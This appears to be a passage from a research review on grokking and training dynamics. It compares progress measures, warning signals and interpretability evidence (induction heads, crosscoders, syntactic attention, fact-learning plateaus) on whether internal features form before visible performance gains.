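To find out whether low rank causes grokking, Mehendale and Chopra imposed it from the start by writing a weight matrix as a product AB with a narrow middle dimension. Splitting a matrix in two changes the speed of learning by itself, so they compared each capped product with a full-width one. In a separate MLP, the ordinary network grokked at about step 12,500, the full-width product at about step 1,700, and the product capped at rank 32 at about step 4,100. The cap therefore slowed learning, although it would have seemed to speed it up if compared only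 with the ordinary network.

In the transformer, all five control networks with a full-width embedding grokked, but 15 of the 20 with a cap on the embedding's rank did not. The caps were 32, 24, 16 and 8, and the finished embedding needs only about eight directions, so most of the caps left room for the solution. Four of five networks grokked at rank 24 but only one of five at rank 32, which suggests that five runs per cap are too few to compare individual caps. Capping the rank of the weights entering the MLP at 32 barely changed the average time to grokking, while tighter caps mostly delayed or prevented it.

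Low rank is therefore mainly a consequence of grokking. The experiments don't rule out that compression helps with the last part of the rise in accuracy, since just over a third of the second fall in rank came before accuracy reached 95%.

### A long plateau where progress measures barely lead

Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, studied a task on which the standard progress measures gave almost no warning of the jump. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 47 and decides whether one is even and the other odd. In one typical run, it fitted its training examples by epoch 375 but did not reach 95% held-out accuracy until around epoch 9,600. Each epoch was one update on the whole training set.

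The correct outputs form a checkerboard when laid out in a grid of all pairs of numbers. Lin and Wang computed restricted loss by keeping only the checkerboard part of the network's outputs, along with their average. In four runs, this loss stayed near chance throughout the plateau and began to fall only about 50 epochs before held-out loss did. The distance of the weights from their starting point, a measure similar to the one Barak and colleagues used for sparse parity, levelled off early. The share of activity in the last hidden layer that followed the checkerboard stayed near zero until around the jump.

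None of these measures gave advance warning of the jump, but this doesn't prove that no feature had formed. Restricted loss and the hidden-layer measure detect only the finished rule. An intermediate result, such as whether each number is odd or even, could have grown stronger in an earlier layer without affecting either measure.

### Brief changes in weight decay

Lin and Wang's alternative is to disturb the network and see what happens later. They took a checkpoint from the plateau, changed weight decay slightly for 500 epochs, restored it, and trained until the network generalised. From each checkpoint they made ten such branches, five with more weight decay and five with less. The largest increase was from 5.0 to 5.25, which would shrink the weights by an extra 12% if the gradient didn't respond. For each branch they recorded

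$$\Delta T = T_{\text{branch}} - T_{\text{original}}$$

where T is the time to reach a chosen held-out accuracy.

Early in the plateau, ΔT followed no stable pattern. From about epoch 5,000 in the typical run, branches with larger increases in weight decay generalised earlier, and those with larger decreases generalised later. Held-out accuracy was still at chance then, and took roughly another 4,000 epochs to reach 90%. The total size of the weights had barely changed, so it can't explain the new pattern. The same ordering appeared before the jump on sparse parity and modular addition.

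The late branches also ended up closer to the original network. Lin and Wang took the checkpoints at which a branch and the original each reached 95% accuracy, and averaged their weights in different proportions. For late changes in weight decay, the loss of the averaged networks barely rose above that of the two checkpoints. Late disturbances therefore seem to affect when the network generalises more than which solution it reaches.

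This is good evidence that the network's state changes during the plateau in a way that restricted loss misses. But it isn't a practical warning, because ΔT is unknown until the branch has generalised. Continuing the original run once would show when it jumps, without the need to train ten branches to the end. The full study used 239,260 branches across 70 runs.

The method also can't produce a false-alarm rate, because ΔT has no value for a network that never generalises. Lin and Wang first trained 1,000 networks on the odd-and-even task, and 823 ended below 95% accuracy. They studied 30 of the 105 networks that had a long plateau and a sharp jump.

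The table compares the measures. The leads aren't strictly comparable because the tasks and accuracy thresholds differ.

| Measure | Lead | Knowledge required | Cost | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted loss | About 2,000 steps on addition, to 95% accuracy; about 50 epochs on the odd-and-even task, to the fall in held-out loss | The finished solution | Low once the solution is known | Not scored as an alarm |
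| ILDR | 500–1,300 steps on multiplication | Labelled held-out examples | 41% more training time if measured every 100 steps | Untested |
| Commutator defect | 200–112,000 steps | Training batches | 20 extra gradient computations per measurement | Possible in networks without weight decay |
| Effective rank | None: steepest fall about 900 steps late | Weights | One matrix decomposition per checkpoint | Early fall occurs in all networks |
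| Weight-decay changes | About 4,000 epochs, known only afterwards | Labelled held-out examples and completed branches | About 3,400 extra training runs per network | Undefined |

### Alarms tested on networks that never improve

Few studies check a warning signal for false alarms in networks that never make the jump, and in those that do, a good result can easily disappear. Mehendale and Chopra tried 63 combinations of measure, baseline period and threshold on MLPs. Only one, based on the length of the gradient, gave early warning in all 15 networks that grokked and no false alarms in the five trained on random labels. With a shorter baseline period, it gave false alarms in all five. They treat the result as exploratory, which seems right given how many combinations they tried.

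One alarm is based on how closely each hidden unit follows a single wave. In transformers, it went off before the jump in nearly every network that grokked, but it also went off in all seven that did not. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) tested a different signal on new runs, five that grokked and 12 that did not. Lowering the threshold gave earlier alarms but more false ones. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) proposes further predictors, including how much held-out accuracy varies under dropout, but only for modular addition.

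Howe ran the largest test, with 466 grokking runs. On handwritten digits, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay. This forecaster stopped working when an intervention held the size of the weights fixed, because it relied on that size to avoid false alarms. On modular arithmetic, no forecaster kept false alarms to 5%. Some networks that never generalised developed more of the apparent structure than successful networks had before their jump. Another signal, which needed no labels, appeared 34,200 steps before the jump in earlier runs but failed a preregistered test on new ones.

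Howe had more success where the mechanism was already known. Thirty small transformers learned an artificial language in which they could predict repeated passages by copying what came next the first time. This ability depends on an earlier component, an attention head that attends to the previous token. The head formed a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, and runs that formed it sooner also tended to gain the ability sooner (a correlation of 0.977). An alarm based on training loss predicted the order of the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of notice.

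Howe then fixed the forecast as a 300-step window and tested it on new networks. It was right for all ten networks with a wider architecture and for nine of ten trained on a different language. But in a language designed so that the previous token was useful for another reason, it falsely predicted copying in all ten networks that could not learn to copy. Requiring early signs of copying as well removed these false predictions. Halving the learning rate made the gap between the head forming and the ability appearing 2.3 times as long, so a window measured on one set of runs can fail when the training settings change.

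## Evidence from language-model training

Language models also learn to copy repeated passages, as Howe's small transformers did, but their overall loss usually keeps falling while they learn this. Individual skills could still plateau, because the overall loss averages over many skills.

### How an average hides its steps

Suppose five skills contribute equally to a model's loss, and the loss on each one is

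$$L_T(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/T)^4}$$

where t is the training step and T is the step at which the model has half learned the skill. Let T be 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 for the five skills.

| Step | Loss on the fourth skill (T = 8,000) | Average over all five |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.887 |
| 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.699 |
| 4,000 | 0.941 | 0.500 |
| 8,000 | 0.500 | 0.301 |
| 16,000 | 0.059 | 0.113 |
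| 32,000 | 0.004 | 0.013 |

From step 1,000 to step 16,000, the average loss across the five skills falls by 0.19 or 0.20 each time t doubles, which is almost a straight line on a logarithmic time axis. By step 4,000 the average has halved, while the loss on the fourth skill has fallen by only 6%. The average falls smoothly because the skills have different onset times. If all five had the same onset time T, the average would drop as abruptly as the loss on each skill does.

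Rare skills are even harder to detect in the average loss. If a skill matters for one token in a thousand, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by 3, the average falls by only 0.003.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, look for such steps by grouping examples whose losses change at similar times. When a model learned to add three-digit numbers, this grouping recovered the digit positions but not the skill of carrying. To find carrying, they also had to split each example's change in loss by direction in weight space:

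$$\Delta L(x) \approx \sum_b \bigl(b\cdot\nabla L(x)\bigr)\bigl(b\cdot\Delta\theta\bigr)$$

Here Δθ is the change in the weights and each b is one direction. The full method adds a correction for curvature. Suppose the weights move by 0.1 along each of two directions, and the loss has slope −3 along one and +2 along the other. The contributions are −0.3 and +0.2, so the example's loss falls by only 0.1. Progress along one direction can therefore be hidden even in the loss on a single example.

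Their test for a hidden breakthrough finds the point where a curve accelerates most and checks whether the overall loss has levelled off by then. Even a gradual curve has such a point, so the test shows when a change happened but not that it was sudden. It also doesn't show what was forming beforehand.

### Grammar: attention first, ability second

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues gave an early example of an internal structure that appears before the ability it supports. They trained BERT to predict hidden words in books and Wikipedia. In such models, some attention heads come to focus on a word's grammatical neighbours, such as the verb that a noun is the object of. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a test in which the model should score "These patients do respect themselves" higher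 than the same sentence with "himself", and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

In all three runs, the attention structure appeared abruptly, and BLiMP accuracy jumped soon afterwards. Both changes happened during a steep drop in training loss between about steps 20,000 and 30,000, so the structure did not form on a plateau. The jumps also appeared in continuous measures, so the choice of metric doesn't explain them.

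To test cause, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatical neighbours. The results after 100,000 steps were:

| Attention to grammatical neighbours | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75 |

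The penalty raised the loss and lowered BLiMP accuracy, so it may have damaged the model in general. But the reward raised the loss much more and left BLiMP accuracy unchanged, which suggests that the attention structure has a specific role in grammar. The evidence is only moderate, because the 7-point difference and the 13-point difference after 300,000 steps are each about two standard errors. Chen and colleagues call the structure necessary for grammatical ability, yet the penalised models still scored above chance. Across 25 separately trained BERT models, those with more of the structure were no better at grammar.

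The penalised models also improved at using contexts of different lengths in separate jumps, starting with the longest, but averaging over these jumps made their validation loss fall smoothly.

### Later work on grammar and the readout

Studies of the Pythia models found the same order and another reason for the delay. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models predict "are" or "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". (This is Matteo He, not the He who studied modular addition.) At training step 512 of 143,000, a probe on the last hidden state of the 6.9-billion-parameter model distinguished singular from plural subjects almost perfectly, while the model's verb predictions were at chance. A probe on the words of the prompt alone also stayed near chance.

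The model scores each word by multiplying the hidden state h by that word's row w in the readout. Between two checkpoints, the score changes by

$$\Delta h\cdot w + h\cdot\Delta w + \Delta h\cdot\Delta w$$

so it can improve because the hidden state changes, the readout changes, or both. In Pythia, the readout reorganised most between steps 512 and 1,600. But when He and colleagues combined the hidden states from step 512 with readouts from other intermediate checkpoints, even the best combination was at chance. A slow readout therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the hidden states probably had to change too.

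They also trained small models with different learning rates for the readout. A faster readout closed the gap between probe and output sooner, with little effect on the final loss. This experiment tested cause directly, but it used only one 31-million-parameter model per setting, and the property studied was how common the next token is, not grammatical number.

Accuracy can also stay at chance when a model's output already contains a signal about the subject's number. Suppose a model favours the singular verb by 3 points after singular subjects and by 1 point after plural ones. It always picks the singular verb, so it scores 50%. Comparing the average score difference for singular and plural subjects would reveal the signal. The models' overall loss was still falling at this stage, so the only plateau was in accuracy on this skill.

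Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured when the same ability emerged in a smaller Pythia model. A probe's accuracy at decoding the verb's number rose most steeply around step 297, and the model's accuracy on agreement rose most steeply around step 1,414. The true gap between the two may be smaller, because some of the probe's early rise may come from recognising the last word before the verb. A rule that uses only that word predicts the verb's number 85% of the time, and the probe reached 93% only after about 1,000 steps.

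Wang and colleagues' main measure, Concept Energy, tracks whether the gradient is concentrated in the directions a probe uses. A subspace of 15 directions out of 1,024 would hold about 1.5% of the squared gradient by chance. The subspace's score is the base-2 logarithm of its actual share divided by this chance share, so an actual share of 6% scores log₂ 4 = 2. Concept Energy is this score minus the score for a probe trained on random labels. Its first clear peak came before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 of 12 properties in one model and 9 of 12 in another. When Wang and colleagues instead used the step at which half the total energy had accumulated, that step came before the steepest rise for only 4 of 12 properties in each model. They caution that the measure doesn't show that a model uses a property.

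### Induction heads

The best-known sudden change in language-model training involves copying. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If "Mrs Dursley" occurs early in a text and "Mrs" occurs again, an induction head raises the score of "Dursley". It relies on a head in an earlier layer that records the previous token at each position. The induction head uses this record to find a position that follows an earlier "Mrs", and copies the token there.

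"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, this difference rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, where it stayed. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 49% more probability at the 500th position than at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window. The overall loss was already falling before then and briefly fell faster, so no plateau preceded the change.

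Because the heads and the gain appeared together, timing alone could not establish cause. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that a position's attention key could include the previous token:

$$k_j' = \sigma k_j + (1-\sigma)k_{j-1}$$

where σ is a trainable number between 0 and 1. This removes the need for the earlier head. One-layer models, which otherwise never made the jump, now made it, and deeper models made it sooner. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. For large models the evidence was only correlational, and some had as few as 15 checkpoints. The authors note that a third change, such as learning to combine layers, could have produced both the heads and the gain.

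Later work supported the link in simple settings. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a sudden drop in loss on an artificial task again coincided with the formation of induction heads. First-layer heads contributed directly to the answers early in training, but by the end, removing this direct contribution lowered accuracy by only 0.01 points. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues proved that training in a simplified transformer stays within a 19-dimensional part of weight space. In their experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the induction head, and the time until it emerged grew with the square of the context length.

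The broader claim that induction heads provide most in-context learning in large models now looks weaker. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes induction heads from function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task shown by the examples in a prompt. The two mechanisms are distinct but correlated in Pythia and GPT-2 models, so an association between induction heads and in-context learning could partly reflect the effect of function-vector heads.

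### Following features across checkpoints

Probes can only find properties that a researcher thinks to look for. Crosscoders avoid this by learning a shared list of features from many checkpoints at once. Let $a^\theta(x)$ be the activations for input x at checkpoint θ. The crosscoder combines the activations from every checkpoint into one sparse set of feature strengths f(x), then reconstructs each checkpoint separately:

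$$\hat a^{\theta}(x) = W^{\theta}f(x) + b^{\theta}$$

Each column of $W^\theta$ belongs to one feature, and its length shows how strongly that feature is present at checkpoint θ. If the length is near zero at one checkpoint and large at a later one, the feature formed in between.

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu et al., 2025) applied this method to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models. Most features that were absent at the start began to form around step 1,000, some gradually and others abruptly. Feature directions before and after that step were nearly perpendicular. Features that a language model rated as more complex tended to peak later, but the correlation was weak (0.31).

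In the larger model, features for the previous token appeared around steps 1,000–5,000, and those for continuing repeated patterns mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits the mechanism of induction heads, but the second group mostly appeared 7–70% of the way through training, later than the jump, which Olsson and colleagues placed at roughly 1–2% for large models. The two methods may be detecting different things, since a head can begin to copy before the middle layer that Ge and colleagues studied has many separate features for copying.

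They also estimated each feature's effect on tasks such as subject–verb agreement by multiplying the feature's strength by the slope of the task score with respect to that strength. This approximates the effect of removing the feature from a given checkpoint, but it doesn't test whether the ability would still have developed if the feature had never formed.

A feature's importance can also fall and then recover. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, one Pythia feature detects the singular noun "woman". Of its total effect across three checkpoints, 55% came at 1 billion tokens, 10% at 4 billion and 34% at 286 billion. The two crosscoder studies show how features develop over training, but they do not show that features form while performance is flat, because neither study requires a plateau in the loss.

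### A real plateau: learning facts about people

The closest match to the plateaus in small algorithmic tasks comes from an experiment on learning facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 44 million parameters on made-up biographies of people, each with a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. They measured the loss only on the attribute values, and tested the model on sentence templates it had not seen for that person, so repeating a memorised sentence would not help.

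If a model has learned only how common each attribute value is, its loss on attributes equals the entropy of the values, which is ln 4 for four equally common birthplaces. The models' loss quickly fell to this level and stayed there for a long time before they began to learn facts about individuals. The level of the plateau shows that they had not yet learned which values belonged to which individuals.

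During the plateau, attention from the attribute position to the person's name steadily increased. To test whether this affected learning, Zucchet and colleagues saved one model at several stages of training, then trained new models from scratch, using a saved checkpoint's attention patterns throughout in place of their own. Patterns from later in the plateau made learning faster, and patterns from after the plateau removed it. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those from an untrained model, probably because the early model attended to words that indicate the type of attribute and neglected the name. The useful attention patterns therefore formed before the performance gain, but only after the patterns had first become less useful.

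The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people, likely because learning to attend to names takes longer when each name appears less often. A model may also have to see each person several times before it can tell that the attributes belong to that person, but this can't by itself explain the plateau, since the patched models learned without one even though they saw no extra biographies. When some people appeared more often than others, the plateau was shorter, but the models then learned about the rarer people more slowly.

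Recurrent models went through the same three phases, so attention alone doesn't explain them. These models may have a similar problem carrying the name forward to the attribute, but the patching experiment doesn't test this.

One part of the recall mechanism formed within a few hundred training steps. It was a first-layer attention head that gathered the parts of each name at the name's last token. The researchers suggest that this helped the model predict which sentence template would come next. A component can therefore form early because it helps with an easier prediction, then become part of a mechanism that isn't complete until much later.

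### How training builds features that don't help with the next token

A feature can also form at a position where it doesn't help with the next token at all. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* explains this by splitting the gradient into three parts. Take the activations at one layer and position i, and let $L_j$ be the loss on the prediction made at position j. Let $L_j^{\text{stop}}$ be the same loss, but with no gradient allowed to pass through the chosen activations. Then

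$$g_{\text{direct}} = \nabla\bigl(L_i - L_i^{\text{stop}}\bigr)$$

$$g_{\text{pre-cached}} = \nabla\sum_{j\ne i}\bigl(L_j - L_j^{\text{stop}}\bigr)$$

$$g_{\text{shared}} = \nabla\sum_j L_j^{\text{stop}}$$

The full gradient is the sum of a direct, a pre-cached, and a shared part. The direct part comes from predicting the next token. The pre-cached part comes from later predictions that use the activations through attention. The shared part arises because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so learning a feature where it is useful also creates it elsewhere.

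One experiment shows why the pre-cached part can be essential. The first half of each sequence is random, and the second half repeats whichever token most often followed "A" in the first half. To solve this task, a transformer has to mark every position right after an "A", although the mark doesn't help predict the next random token. When the researchers blocked gradients between positions, the model could not learn the task.

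When training uses Adam, the paper estimates each part's influence by keeping a separate running average for each one. Naidu and colleagues' experiments would need this adaptation. In Othello, some board squares don't affect which moves are legal next. In a model that predicts legal moves, the direct part had no clear effect for these squares, while the pre-cached and shared parts both helped the feature form. Probes could recover these squares, but less accurately than squares that do affect the next move.

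For a model trained on simple children's stories, blocking gradients between positions raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, which roughly halves the typical probability of the correct token. Yet probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations still worked about as well. These features evidently come mostly from predicting the next token, unlike other information the model needs.

None of these experiments isolates a loss plateau, but researchers could use the same split to study one by blocking the pre-cached part of the gradient. That part can build a feature only if some later prediction already depends on the feature, at least weakly, while the shared part has no such requirement. If a feature stops forming when the pre-cached part is blocked, the network was probably already using it a little. If it still forms, it may be a side effect of learning at other positions.

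### A feature that arrives with the gain

Useful internal structure does not always appear early. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, Chaudhari trained a small transformer to predict line breaks in artificial text with a fixed line width. This requires tracking how many characters are already on the line. The model came to represent this count as a position along a curve in its activations, and the curve emerged at the same time as accurate line-break predictions.

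Removing the directions that contain the count had no effect early in training, but did more and more damage as the curve formed. This is good evidence that the model came to use the count, and it gives no sign that the count was present but unused beforehand. Chaudhari also found that smaller initial weights delayed the transition, as they do in the simple product of two weights. The delay is consistent with an escape from a saddle point, but doesn't by itself show that a useful feature was forming in the meantime.
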